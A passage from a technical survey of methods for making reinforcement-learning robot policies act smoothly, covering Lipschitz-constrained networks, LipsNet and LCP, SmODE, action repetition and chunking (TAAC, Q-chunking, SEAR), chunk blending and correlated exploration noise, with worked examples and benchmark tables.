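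The filter also weakens exploration. If an agent adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each action, the noise in the filtered command has a standard deviation of 0.17. In *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) trained simulated humanoids to walk. The average return was 24.98 with a filter and 28.87 without smoothing. They suggest reduced exploration as a reason for the lower return.

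### Limiting every layer of the network

The network itself can also limit how much its output changes when its input changes. Each layer of an ordinary network multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a constant and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the spectral norm σ(W), which is the largest factor by which W can stretch an input. Spectral normalisation rescales the matrix to

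W_SN = δ · W / σ(W)

Each layer then has a constant of at most δ, so a network with L layers has a constant of at most δ^L. With three layers and δ = 2, the limit is 8. *TACO* (2025), a controller for acrobatic flight, uses this method and multiplies the limit by the scaling factors on its inputs and outputs.

A limit built into the policy network constrains its actions for every pair of inputs, including states that never came up in training, whereas a penalty acts only on the states in the training data.

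The limit can be much stricter than intended, because it is calculated as if every layer stretched the same direction by its maximum amount. Suppose one layer doubles x and halves y, and the next halves x and doubles y. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the layer-by-layer limit is 4. Normalising each layer's constant to 1 makes the network output only a quarter of its input.

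Other designs avoid some of this loss. *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) replaces ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts small groups of values within a layer. The network has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and multiplying its output by K gives a constant of K. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) used pendulum swing-up and Pong to test policies with guaranteed limits on their Lipschitz constants. Those with low limits withstood noise and deliberate attacks much better than ordinary policies.

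A policy can oscillate even with a guaranteed limit on its Lipschitz constant. In the original tracking task, the policy a = 2s has a Lipschitz constant of only 2, yet it reverses the gap at every step forever. A limit of 0.5 prevents this but leaves at least half of each gap open. The designer has to choose a limit close to what the task requires, which is 1 here but usually unknown for a real robot.

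### LipsNet: a limit that varies with the state

A robot may need a sharp response when it stumbles and a gentle one when it stands still. Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, proposed a network that adjusts its own limit. Its output is

a(x) = K(x) · f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε)

Here f is an ordinary network, and ∇f is its Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which its outputs change with its inputs. A second, small network computes K(x), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For example, if f(x) = 100x, dividing by the slope of 100 gives x, and multiplying by K = 2 gives an action of 2x. The action has a slope of 2 no matter how steep f is.

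The slope of LipsNet's output equals K(x) only where f is a straight line and K(x) is constant. For example, if K(x) = 1 and f(x) = tanh x, dividing f by its slope gives ½ sinh 2x, whose slope at x = 1 is 3.8 instead of 1. K(x) is also not fixed in advance: a term in the training loss discourages large values, but the network can still learn them if they increase return enough. LipsNet therefore controls sensitivity more directly than a penalty on actions does, but it does not guarantee a bound as firmly as a fixed limit on every layer does.

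*Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* applies the same normalisation to walking, again with a network that sets the limit for each state.

### LipsNet++: filtering the observations first

*LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats noise and sensitivity separately, because making a policy less sensitive to noise also weakens its response to real changes. A Fourier filter layer reduces noise in the observations, and a controller layer then chooses the action.

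According to Deep Paper, a research-summary website, the filter layer uses a Fourier transform to split the last N observations into frequencies. It multiplies each frequency by a learned factor and converts the result back into observations. A penalty keeps the factors small, so the network tends to keep only the frequencies that help it earn reward.

Suppose the last four readings of an angle are 0.50, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.52, which alternate by 0.01 either side of an average of 0.51. If the layer multiplies the alternation by 0.1, the latest reading becomes 0.511. But if the readings are 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 because the joint has moved, the same filter changes the last one to 0.5155. The controller at first receives only 78% of the movement, so filtering the input causes some delay too. Unlike a filter added after training, this one is trained together with the controller, which can adapt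 to the delay.

The controller layer adds the size of the Jacobian to the training loss instead of dividing by the Jacobian as LipsNet does. This makes the network faster to run, but it penalises sensitivity rather than limiting it.

Song, Chen and colleagues report that LipsNet++ had the best noise robustness and smoothness of the methods they compared, in simulation and on small real vehicles. Deep Paper describes a test in which the vehicles had to follow a path and avoid an obstacle while the experimenters added noise to the sensors. As the noise increased, an ordinary network's return collapsed while LipsNet++'s stayed high. In one very noisy trial, the vehicle with the ordinary network crashed and the one with LipsNet++ finished the task. In Ahn and colleagues' independent comparison, however, a simple temporal penalty kept more of the return under strong smoothing.

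### LCP: a constraint that becomes a penalty

Lipschitz-constrained policies (LCP), the method that Chen, He and colleagues developed for humanoids, also end up with a penalty, despite the name. The derivation starts from a constraint:

maximise J(π) subject to max over s, a of ‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖² ≤ K²

The gradient measures how quickly the log-probability of an action changes with the observation. Nobody can check every state and action, so the method replaces the maximum with an average over recorded ones. It then moves the constraint into the objective with a fixed weight λ:

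maximise J(π) − λ E[ ‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖² ]

K no longer appears, and nothing adjusts λ if the policy is too sensitive. *DAMP* accurately says that the penalty "encourages" the policy to respect a Lipschitz constraint.

For a policy with one observation and one action, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and fixed standard deviation σ, the average works out as

E[ (∂ log π/∂s)² ] = (μ′(s)/σ)²

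A slope μ′ of 2 with σ = 0.1 gives a penalty of 400. Halving the slope or doubling σ reduces it to 100. If training can adjust σ, it can therefore lower the penalty by making the policy's actions more random, without making the average action less sensitive.

Chen, He and colleagues compared LCP with a set of smoothness rewards, a low-pass filter and no smoothing. They trained three policies with each method and tested them in 1,000 simulated environments for 10 seconds. Jitter is the third derivative of the action or joint position.

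| Method | Action jitter | Joint position jitter | Energy use | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.19 | 0.41 | 42.7 | 28.87 ± 0.85 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.86 | 0.23 | 32.8 | 24.98 ± 1.29 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.74 | 0.19 | 25.9 | 26.56 ± 0.26 |
| LCP | 3.21 | 0.17 | 24.6 | 26.03 ± 1.51 |

LCP cut action jitter by 92% but also reduced return by 10%. Compared with smoothness rewards, it lowered action jitter by 44% but jitter in the robot's joints by only about 10%, so its main attraction is that one penalty replaces several reward terms.

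The weight of that penalty still needs tuning. Raising it from 0.002 to 0.01 cut action jitter to 0.17, but the return fell to 16.11 and the joints moved at about a quarter of their previous speed. The right weight also depends on the task and algorithm; Kobayashi and Yamanaka used 0.00001 on their simulated benchmarks.

The penalty's effect also depends on which inputs it covers. The humanoid policies received a history of past observations as well as the current one. When the penalty covered only the current observation, action jitter rose from 3.21 to 7.16, because the policy could still respond sharply to changes in the history. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier LCP work applied the same limit in every direction of the input, although a robot may need to react strongly to some changes and yield to others.

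With the same weight of 0.002, LCP policies walked on four real humanoid models, so the weight did not need retuning for each robot. Action jitter was only slightly higher on rough ground than on smooth ground, rising from 1.12 to 1.18 on the Fourier GR1 and from 1.11 to 1.20 on the Unitree H1. The hardware trials included no other smoothing method, so the evidence that LCP beats the alternatives comes only from simulation. The robots only walked, and Chen, He and colleagues suggest running and jumping as further tests.

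### Policies with an internal state that moves gradually

A Lipschitz limit on a network without memory cannot remove noise from its input. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ODE-Based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, give the policy neurons a memory that can move only gradually. Each neuron in their network, SmODE, has a hidden state x that follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE):

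dx/dt = f · (g − x)

The neuron's state moves towards a target g at a rate f. Both depend on the neuron's inputs and have trainable parameters. The smaller f is, the more heavily the neuron filters and the more slowly it responds.

The network solves this equation numerically. With a time step of 1, each iteration changes the state to

x_new = (x + f g) / (1 + f)

At f = 0.25, this is 0.8x + 0.2g, the same as the output filter described earlier. At f = 4, it is 0.2x + 0.8g. A trained network can therefore filter heavily in quiet conditions and lightly when the task requires a fast response. SmODE runs six iterations for each action, so with f = 0.25 and a constant target, the state moves 74% of the way to the target before the next action.

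The internal state also limits how fast a neuron can change. If the state starts at zero and its target stays between −M and M, the state stays in that range too. The two are then at most 2M apart, so the state changes at a rate of at most 2fM. With f = 0.25 and M = 0.4, that is 0.2 per unit of time, however far the observation jumps. But when f is 2.5 or more, the limit is at least 5M per unit of time, which is weak because the state's whole range is only 2M wide. To make the limit effective, Wang and colleagues add penalties to the policy's loss that keep f and the target small.

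They first tested SmODE on a simulated car changing lanes with noisy observations:

| Policy network | Average change of action, noise 0.05 | Return, noise 0.05 | Average change of action, noise 0.20 | Return, noise 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.312 | −1.11 | 0.964 | −3.09 |
| LipsNet | 0.069 | −0.89 | 0.221 | −1.11 |
| SmODE | 0.061 | −0.78 | 0.176 | −0.93 |

At the higher noise level, SmODE changed its actions 82% less than the ordinary network, but only 20% less than LipsNet. On eight further simulated tasks with two noise levels each, SmODE had the smallest average change in actions in all 16 cases and the highest or tied-highest return in 14. On the two-legged Walker, the ordinary network's return fell from 5,663 to 1,597 as the noise increased, while SmODE's fell from 6,039 to 5,037. LipsNet's return at the higher noise level was 4,981.

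Wang and colleagues report identical returns for SmODE on Walker in their main comparison and an ablation, but its average change of action is 0.94 in the first and 0.73 in the second, so the exact figure is uncertain. Both are lower than LipsNet's 1.05. The research groups behind LipsNet, LipsNet++ and SmODE overlap, so SmODE's lead over LipsNet still needs independent confirmation.

When SmODE acts, it carries its hidden state from one step to the next, but during training it starts each calculation with the state at zero. The updates therefore improve a policy that lacks the memory the acting policy uses.

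### What the limits cost in computation

| Method | Extra work in training | Extra work for each action |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter added afterwards | None | One weighted sum per command |
| Spectral normalisation | Find each matrix's spectral norm after an update | None if the network stores the rescaled weights |
| LipsNet | Compute the Jacobian and differentiate through it | Compute the Jacobian and run the network for K |
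| LipsNet++ | Penalise the Jacobian and train the filter | Fourier transform of recent observations |
| LCP | Differentiate the gradient penalty | None |
| SmODE | Training takes 2 to 3 times as long | Six solver iterations |

LipsNet's Jacobian is the most awkward of these extra computations to run on a robot. Ordinary backpropagation computes the Jacobian one output at a time, so a policy with 12 motor commands needs about 12 backward passes before each action. LCP adds computation only during training, where its second derivatives take more GPU memory.

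### The 2024 benchmark of penalties, networks and combinations

Christmann and colleagues published the first broad comparison of these approaches in 2024, before LipsNet++ and SmODE appeared. They used PPO to train nine policies per method on each of eight tasks. They applied spectral normalisation only to the output layer, which does not limit the sensitivity of the whole network. Liu-Lipschitz learns a limit for every layer and penalises the product of the limits. The table shows three of the tasks.

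| Method | Robot hand: return | Smoothness | Imitating a gait: return | Smoothness | Following speed commands: return | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,025 | 1.82 | 697 | 0.68 | 5.98 | 0.40 |
| CAPS | 4,421 | 1.63 | 689 | 0.70 | 5.99 | 0.40 |
| L2C2 | 5,190 | 1.64 | 697 | 0.52 | 5.86 | 0.52 |
| Spectral normalisation | 166 | 0.09 | 522 | 0.63 | 5.71 | 0.35 |
| Liu-Lipschitz | 1,213 | 1.28 | 644 | 0.66 | 5.34 | 0.24 |
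| LipsNet | 4,784 | 1.77 | 682 | 0.65 | 5.86 | 0.30 |
| LipsNet with CAPS | 3,923 | 1.58 | 673 | 0.60 | 5.91 | 0.28 |
| LipsNet with L2C2 | 4,913 | 1.57 | 678 | 0.52 | 5.83 | 0.26 |

Spectral normalisation and Liu-Lipschitz lost most of the return on the robot hand. LipsNet kept far more of it but was unreliable on other tasks. On the pendulum, its smoothness score, where lower is smoother, was 0.94, compared with 0.77 for the ordinary policy.

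Christmann and colleagues recommended combining LipsNet with L2C2, which made actions 26.8% smoother on average and, they reported, reduced the return by at most 2.8%. However, the return on Reacher, one of the tasks included in these figures, was 3.6% worse. The figures exclude Ant and LunarLander, where results varied widely between methods. On LunarLander, the combination's return was −281, compared with 170 for the ordinary policy, while on Ant it raised the return from 833 to 1,684. They suspected that the LunarLander policies had converged on smooth behaviour too early and suggested changing the penalty weights during training, as CATS later did.

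The differences shrank on a real four-legged robot. Most policies had trained in simulations that randomly varied properties such as friction and sensor noise, which by itself made the actions smoother. When the robot imitated a gait or did a handstand, several methods produced rougher actions than the ordinary policy trained this way. L2C2, alone or with LipsNet, gave the best balance of smoothness and return. When the experimenters lifted the robot or flipped it over, ordinary policies oscillated, but the policy that combined LipsNet and L2C2 stopped moving until they set the robot upright again.

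## Committing to an action for several steps

Filters and constrained networks limit how far an action can move in one step. Choosing actions less often can also steady a policy. The simplest version holds each action for k steps. At 50 steps a second, an agent that holds each action for ten steps can change its command at most five times a second.

Repeating each action also widens the action gap, so errors in the value estimates are less likely to change the policy's choice. In the earlier example, reducing the decision rate from 50 to 5 per second cuts the chance of choosing the worse action from 44% to 8%.

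### What repetition costs

*Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Mazzolini et al., 2020) treats repeating an action as a change to the task. In its k-persistent decision process, the agent picks an action, the environment applies it for k steps, and the agent receives the discounted sum of the k rewards. The discount factor between decisions becomes γ^k, which is about 0.90 for γ = 0.99 and k = 10.

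An agent that can choose at every step can also repeat itself, so persistence never raises the best achievable return. To limit the loss, Metelli and colleagues compare a policy π that acts at every step with the same policy consulted only at every k-th step:

‖Q^π − Q_k^π‖ ≤ [ γ(1 − γ^{k−1}) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^k)) ] · D

D measures how much the future changes if the agent repeats its old action for one step instead of following the policy. With γ = 0.99, the factor in square brackets is 0 for k = 1, 50 for k = 2, 75 for k = 4 and 87 for k = 8, and it never exceeds 99. It is roughly proportional to the share of steps on which the agent uses an old action, which is a half at k = 2 and three quarters at k = 4.

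Without further assumptions, D can be so large that the bound is useless even at k = 2. Metelli and colleagues therefore assume that the task and the policy are smooth:

- Similar states and actions give similar rewards and similar next states, with Lipschitz constants L_r and L_P.
- The policy chooses similar actions in similar states, with constant L_π.
- The state moves an average distance of at most L_T in one step.

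Under these assumptions,

D ≤ L_Q [ (L_π + 1) L_T + σ ], with L_Q = L_r / (1 − γ max(L_P + 1, L_P(1 + L_π)))

Here σ is the typical distance between two actions drawn from the policy in the same state, and it is zero for a deterministic policy. Persisting with an action loses little reward if the action remains nearly right as the state changes. This happens when the state changes slowly, the policy's actions vary little between similar states and between draws in the same state, and the reward does not depend sharply on the exact state or action.

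The second bound holds only if γ max(L_P + 1, L_P(1 + L_π)) is below 1. In a slow system, two states that are far apart are still about as far apart one step later, so L_P is close to 1 and γ would have to be below about 0.5. The bound therefore does not apply at the usual γ of 0.99. It indicates what keeps the loss from persistence small, but it cannot be used to estimate that loss in a typical task.

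### The best number of repeats

Metelli and colleagues also developed an algorithm that can use the same recorded data to estimate action values for any k. It makes one ordinary update, with target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and then k − 1 updates that keep the recorded action, with target r + γQ(s′, a). The table shows the average return on four of their eight tasks.

| Task | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
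|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 170 | 177 | 240 | 10 | 10 |
| Mountain Car | −111 | −104 | −97 | −94 | −94 |
| LunarLander | −166 | −13 | 1 | 2 | −44 |
| Pendulum | −117 | −113 | −154 | −283 | −339 |

Since persistence cannot raise the best achievable return, the improvements must come from easier learning. Longer persistence can also reduce the return abruptly. On cart-pole, going from four repeats to eight cut the return from 240 to 10, presumably because the pole fell before the agent could respond.

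The highest returns came with 64 repeats on Hopper and 16 on Walker. However, every return on those two robots was below 110, while policies in other studies earn thousands on robots with the same names. These agents had probably barely learned to move, so the results provide little evidence about how often a walking robot should choose an action.

### Learning when to keep the last action

A fixed number of repeats treats every state alike. In 2021, Chen and colleagues, who introduced the action oscillation ratio, proposed the Policy Inertia Controller for agents that choose from a list of actions. It mixes an ordinary policy, π_core, with a distribution that puts all its probability on the previous action:

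π(a | s_t, a_{t−1}) = μ · δ(a, a_{t−1}) + (1 − μ) · π_core(a | s_t)

δ is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. The inertia μ lies between 0 and 1, and a second network sets it from the state and the previous action. If the core policy chooses between the two identical heaters at random, an inertia of 0.8 cuts the chance of switching from 50% to 10% per step, and the average number of switches over ten steps from 4.5 to 0.9.

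Chen and colleagues prove that for any core policy, some choice of μ gives an oscillation ratio no higher than the core's and a return no lower. But μ = 0 always satisfies this, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

They train the two parts by nested policy iteration. An inner loop improves the core policy as usual. An outer loop then estimates the value of the mixed policy and adjusts only μ. The mixed policy provably never gets worse, provided that the inertia satisfies

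μ ≤ min ΔQ / (N · C · Σ t γ^t), with N at least 4

where ΔQ is the core's improvement in action value, taken wherever it is smallest, and C is an upper limit on the advantages. For long episodes with γ = 0.99, the sum is 9,900. If the core improves by at least 0.1 everywhere and C is 1, μ can be at most 0.0000025. The guarantee therefore covers only levels of inertia too small to matter.

In experiments on four simulated driving tasks and four Atari games, the controller changed its action less often than soft actor-critic and a deep Q-network (DQN), which picks the action with the highest learned value. Returns were similar. In one driving example, the inertia was high when the core policy favoured an unnecessary lane change and low when the car needed to change lanes.

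Chen and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies. Agents that could choose to repeat an action 1, 2, 4 or 8 times oscillated less but earned lower returns from the same amount of experience. A penalty of 0.05 per change of action reduced oscillation on a two-way road but backfired at an intersection, where rewards were sparse.

The controller's own objective does not directly reward inertia, and soft actor-critic's bonus for randomness discourages it. When Chen and colleagues reduced the weight of that bonus on the two-way road, inertia rose, the car oscillated less and the return improved.

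### TAAC: comparing the old action with a new one

The Policy Inertia Controller sets its inertia without knowing which new action the core policy will draw. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2021), in *TAAC*, reverse the order, in a method for continuous actions. The actor first proposes a new action â, and the agent then compares its value with that of the previous action. During training, it takes the new action with probability

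exp(Q(s, â)/α) / [ exp(Q(s, â)/α) + exp(Q(s, a_{t−1})/α) ]

where α is the weight on randomness. If α is 0.1 and the new action is better by 0.02, the agent takes it 55% of the time. If it is better by 0.5, the agent takes it 99% of the time. After training, the agent takes whichever option is more probable. It makes the comparison at every step, so it can drop an action as soon as circumstances change.

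Yu and colleagues tested TAAC on 14 tasks with three training runs each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best method on each task gets 1. TAAC averaged 0.96 and soft actor-critic 0.68. Repeating every action three or five times scored 0.78. A method that decided whether to repeat without comparing the previous action with the new one scored 0.69, so the comparison seems to matter more than the option to repeat.

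TAAC had almost no advantage on four running and hopping robots, where it scored 0.90 and soft actor-critic scored 0.89. The rewards on these tasks already guide learning closely, and the simulators hold each action for four or five frames.

The trained agents still repeated their previous action on 89% of steps in Mountain Car, 55% when driving through a simulated town and 1% on Half-Cheetah. The repeated actions were often well inside the allowed range, so its limits did not force the repetition. Yu and colleagues suggest that the old and new actions often had nearly equal values. Frequent repetition does not guarantee smooth motion, because the command can still jump a long way when it changes.

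### Q-chunking

Repetition holds a command constant, but a useful movement may need the command to change. An action chunk can contain the whole movement. Robots that learn from demonstrations already used chunks widely when *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) introduced Q-chunking, which starts with demonstrations and then improves the policy by trial and reward.

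The critic estimates the value of a sequence of h actions, Q(s_t, a_t, …, a_{t+h−1}), and learns from the target

r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{h−1} r_{t+h−1} + γ^h Q(s_{t+h}, next chunk)

Each update carries reward information back h steps. With h = 5, a reward 100 steps away can affect the value of the first step after 20 successive updates instead of 100.

An ordinary critic can also sum several rewards in its target, but this introduces a bias. Suppose old data contains action A followed by B, with a total reward of 0, but the current policy would follow A with C and earn 1. A two-step target gives A a value of 0 because of the outdated choice of B. A chunked critic assigns that value only to the sequence "A then B", not to "A then C". It avoids the bias because the agent executes the whole sequence that the critic evaluates.

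Li, Park and Levine (2025) note in *Decoupled Q-Chunking* that this result holds only if the recorded actions do not depend on what happened during the chunk. Suppose a part slips left or right at random when pushed, and a human demonstrator sees which way it slipped and reaches that way. In the data, "push, then reach left" always succeeds, because it occurs only when the part has slipped left. A robot that commits to the sequence in advance succeeds half the time, but the critic predicts that it will succeed every time.

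Q-chunking gets coherent movements from the demonstrations by training a network to generate similar chunks of actions. The agent samples several chunks and executes the one with the highest value. Chunking did not help without this imitation when Li and colleagues added five-action chunks to RLPD, an online algorithm that does not imitate the demonstrations. Average success over 25 simulated manipulation tasks fell from 67% to 61%.

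On the same tasks, Q-chunking succeeded 86% of the time. The same method without chunks reached 63%, and a version that only summed several rewards in its target reached 50%. The difference was largest when the robot had to handle four cubes, at 73% with chunks and 12% without.

Li and colleagues measured coherence by recording the gripper's position every five steps and averaging the distance between consecutive recorded positions. Pauses and back-and-forth motion make this distance small. On the one task they analysed, the average distance was larger with Q-chunking throughout training, and the robot paused less. But a gripper that moves fast and jerkily in one direction would also score well, so the measure is better evidence of purposeful movement than of smooth commands.

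Li and colleagues tested a variant of the method on a task with three cubes, using chunk lengths of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50. A length of 10 gave the best final result. With 25, the robot learned faster at first but ended up worse, and with 50 it never succeeded. They suggest that very long chunks either make the robot react too slowly or are too hard to learn.

### SEAR: training on long chunks and executing short ones

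A robot can plan ten actions, execute five and then plan again. This shortens its reaction time, but it can fail if the robot always executed all ten during training. An agent trained that way from the same starting position has made decisions only at steps 0, 10, 20 and so on, so at step 5 of a test it may have to choose in a state where it has never made a decision.

*SEAR* (Nagy, Celik and colleagues, 2026), which learns without demonstrations, solves this by executing a random number of actions from each chunk during training, so that the policy makes decisions in many kinds of states. Its critic also learns the value of the first action in a chunk, the first two, and so on up to the whole chunk, so one recorded chunk of ten actions provides ten training targets.

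On 20 hard simulated manipulation tasks, SEAR had a success rate above 80%, averaged over the middle half of the results. The best earlier methods, with and without action chunks, reached about 60%. Adding chunks to one of those methods without SEAR's other changes gave only about 20%.

Executing fewer actions from each chunk helped more with random execution lengths, raising success from 62% to 86%, compared with 56% to 68% without them. The best number of actions to execute was 2 for chunks of 5, between 4 and 6 for chunks of 10, and 7 or 8 for chunks of 20.

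Choosing again after every action did worse than these intermediate lengths, and the robots often paused. This is direct evidence that some commitment helps a policy after training as well as during it. However, SEAR policies trained on chunks of 5 or 10 actions beat the best single-action method even when they executed only one action at a time.

With chunks of ten, SEAR's updates take about twice as long per step as those of SimbaV2, the leading method without chunks. For the same update time, SimbaV2 succeeded 62% of the time and SEAR 48%. SEAR is therefore most useful when experience is harder to get than computation. Nagy and colleagues report that current chunking methods do not work for tasks such as walking, which need fast reactions.

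### How much delay a chunk adds

An agent that has committed to a chunk cannot respond to a disturbance until the chunk ends. Suppose a balancing robot acts 50 times a second, an uncorrected lean grows by 5% per step, and the robot can recover from a lean of up to 10 degrees. The worst case is a push just after a chunk begins, because the lean then grows for the rest of the chunk.

| Chunk length | Longest wait | Growth of the lean | Largest lean from a push that the robot can correct |
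|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | × 1.05 | 9.5° |
| 5 | 0.1 s | × 1.3 | 7.8° |
| 10 | 0.2 s | × 1.6 | 6.1° |
| 25 | 0.5 s | × 3.4 | 3.0° |
| 50 | 1 s | × 11.5 | 0.9° |

Computing time adds to the wait. If a large network needs 0.1 seconds to produce the next chunk and the robot keeps moving during that time, the longest wait with chunks of ten rises to 0.3 seconds, and the largest correctable lean falls from 6.1 to 4.8 degrees.

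The same delay matters little when an arm is moving through empty space, where nothing is likely to disturb it. Several recent methods therefore vary how long the policy commits to an action.

### Choosing the length of a chunk

The critic and the policy can use chunks of different lengths. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* keeps a long chunk in the critic, for fast learning, and trains the policy to output only the first part of that chunk. A second critic estimates the best value this part can reach when extended to a full chunk. The method beat earlier ones on six hard benchmark environments where the agent has to reach a given goal.

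Gireesh, Ju and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that it succeeded 52% of the time on tasks with ordinary rewards, compared with 86% for Q-chunking. Their own method, which lets the agent choose a chunk length in each state, succeeded 96% of the time.

In tests by Gireesh and colleagues, picking the chunk length with the highest estimated value always selected single actions. They attribute this to discounting. If rewards are rare, the value of a k-step chunk is about γ^k V(s_{t+k}), and γ^k is 0.99 for one step but 0.85 for 16.

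This explanation is incomplete, because when the agent makes steady progress towards a reward, V rises and exactly cancels the discount. The collapse to single actions suggests that the learned values did not rise fast enough. Even exact values would not favour long chunks, because choosing more often never lowers the best achievable return.

Their method scores each candidate chunk by (Q^k − V^k)/γ^k, where V^k is a baseline for chunks of length k. It then standardises the scores within each length by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Since V^k and γ^k are the same for every candidate of a given length, standardising cancels them. So the agent picks the chunk that stands out most from the other candidates of its length. The good results may therefore come more from the standardisation than from the baseline.

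*Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses the length at random, giving higher probability to those with higher estimated values. It compares values across lengths directly, so the same bias could affect it.

*ExRL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves an existing robot policy unchanged and uses reinforcement learning only to decide how much of each chunk to execute. For an arm that takes seven commands per step, this means choosing one of 50 lengths for a 50-step chunk instead of adjusting the 350 numbers in it. On a real robot, ExRL brought a cube-stacking policy close to perfect success with about ten minutes of physical interaction. It can only select from movements the original policy proposes, although that policy can also be retrained on the successful attempts.

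Another approach, FFDC, predicts what the robot should observe during the action chunk and checks whether the real observations still match. A push would break the match and end the commitment early, so the robot could react before the chunk finishes.

### Joining one chunk to the next

Executing fewer steps of each chunk creates more boundaries between chunks, and the command can jump at each one. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) attributes these jumps to the time needed to compute a chunk and to the fact that a task can be done well in several ways. For example, one chunk may take the arm to the left of an obstacle and the next may take it to the right.

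Many of these policies turn random noise into a chunk, so they can produce different chunks from the same observation. *Noise-Space Attribution and Control of Chunk-Boundary Artifact* (2026) found that changing only this noise affected the size of the jump and, in some situations, the outcome of the task.

The simplest remedy is to blend overlapping chunks. *ChunkFlow* (2026) shifts the weight evenly from the old chunk to the new one. With an overlap of five steps, the new chunk's weights are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the old chunk holds a command at 0.4 and the new one holds it at −0.4, the robot executes 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4. This removes the jump between chunks, but if the two commands would steer the robot around opposite sides of an obstacle, the middle value steers it straight at the obstacle.

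Real-time chunking (RTC) avoids this by making the new chunk continue the old one. In *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), the robot starts computing a new 32-step chunk after every five steps, guided by the remaining actions in the old chunk. Those actions have full weight for the steps that the robot will execute before the new chunk is ready. The weight then falls gradually to zero, so later actions can respond to new observations. According to *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026), the guidance takes extra computing time, which may reduce performance.

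Other methods train the policy to continue a chunk. One version of RTC fixes the first actions of the new chunk completely. Legato, the method in *Learning Native Continuation*, fixes them at the start and then releases them gradually.

*Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) compared several methods on a robot and reported the motion of one arm joint:

| Method | Highest acceleration (rad/s²) | Jump between chunks (rad) |
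|---|---|---|
| Switch directly to the new chunk | 744 | 0.154 |
| Temporal smoothing | 26 | 0.100 |
| RTC, guidance during execution | 66 | 0.116 |
| RTC, learned in training | 393 | 0.063 |
| Legato | 47 | 0.006 |

Temporal smoothing had the lowest peak acceleration, but its jump between chunks was 16 times Legato's.

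## Exploration noise and policy changes during training

A robot can move jerkily during training even if the policy it is learning is smooth, because most algorithms add random noise to its actions so that it tries new ones. Engineers usually switch this noise off when training ends, but the robot's actions can still be jerky. In *Improving temporal smoothness of deterministic reinforcement learning policies with continuous actions*, De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen trained five TD3 policies to overtake a slow car on a simulated motorway. All five overtook correctly, but three made the sideways steering command oscillate rapidly. The oscillation also vanished and came back within a few training episodes. Behaviour during training can therefore be unsteady both because of the noise and because each learning update changes the policy itself.

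### Why independent noise explores poorly

Suppose each action moves a gripper by the action's value, and the actions are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is independent at every step, the variances add up to 25 after 25 steps, so the displacement has a standard deviation of 5. If the agent draws one random number and keeps it for all 25 steps, the standard deviation is 25.

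Between these extremes, each noise value can keep part of the previous one:

n_t = ρ n_{t−1} + √(1 − ρ²) z_t

Here z_t is a new random number with a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between consecutive noise values. The square root keeps the size of the noise the same for every ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of displacement after 25 steps | Typical change in noise per step |
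|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 8.4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 17.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 24 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 25 | 0 |

Noise that is more correlated over time moves the gripper further and more smoothly. Independent noise would need to be five times larger to move it as far as constant noise does, and the actions would soon hit their limits. *Latent Telepathy* (2026), a study of communicating robots, points out that in policy gradient methods, larger noise also weakens the learning signal from each action by the same factor.

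López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to...Red?*, measured both effects on a simulated Fetch robot arm driven only by noise for 50 steps. The gripper's maximum distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with independent noise and 61.4 cm with strongly correlated noise, which also reduced the jerkiness of the actions 19-fold.

### Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise

TD3's predecessor, DDPG, used Ornstein–Uhlenbeck (OU) noise, which wanders randomly but tends to return to zero:

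n_t = n_{t−1} − θ n_{t−1} dt + σ √dt z_t

The product θ·dt sets the correlation between consecutive noise values. With the common settings θ = 0.15 and dt = 0.01, this correlation is 0.9985, and a deviation takes about 460 steps to halve on average.

Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022) show in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the type of exploration noise can determine whether an agent learns a task. In the Mountain Car task, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Using the engine reduces the reward, so an agent that never reaches the top does best by doing nothing. Random driving earned about the same reward with independent noise (−30.2) as with temporally correlated Ornstein-Uhlenbeck (OU) noise (−30.4), but only the agents trained with OU noise solved the task.

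Mountain Car is an unusually favourable case for broad exploration. In most of the other environments that Hollenstein and colleagues tested, exploring a wider range of states was associated with lower returns.

### State-dependent exploration (gSDE)

Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, made the noise a function of the state:

a_t = μ(s_t) + W z(s_t)

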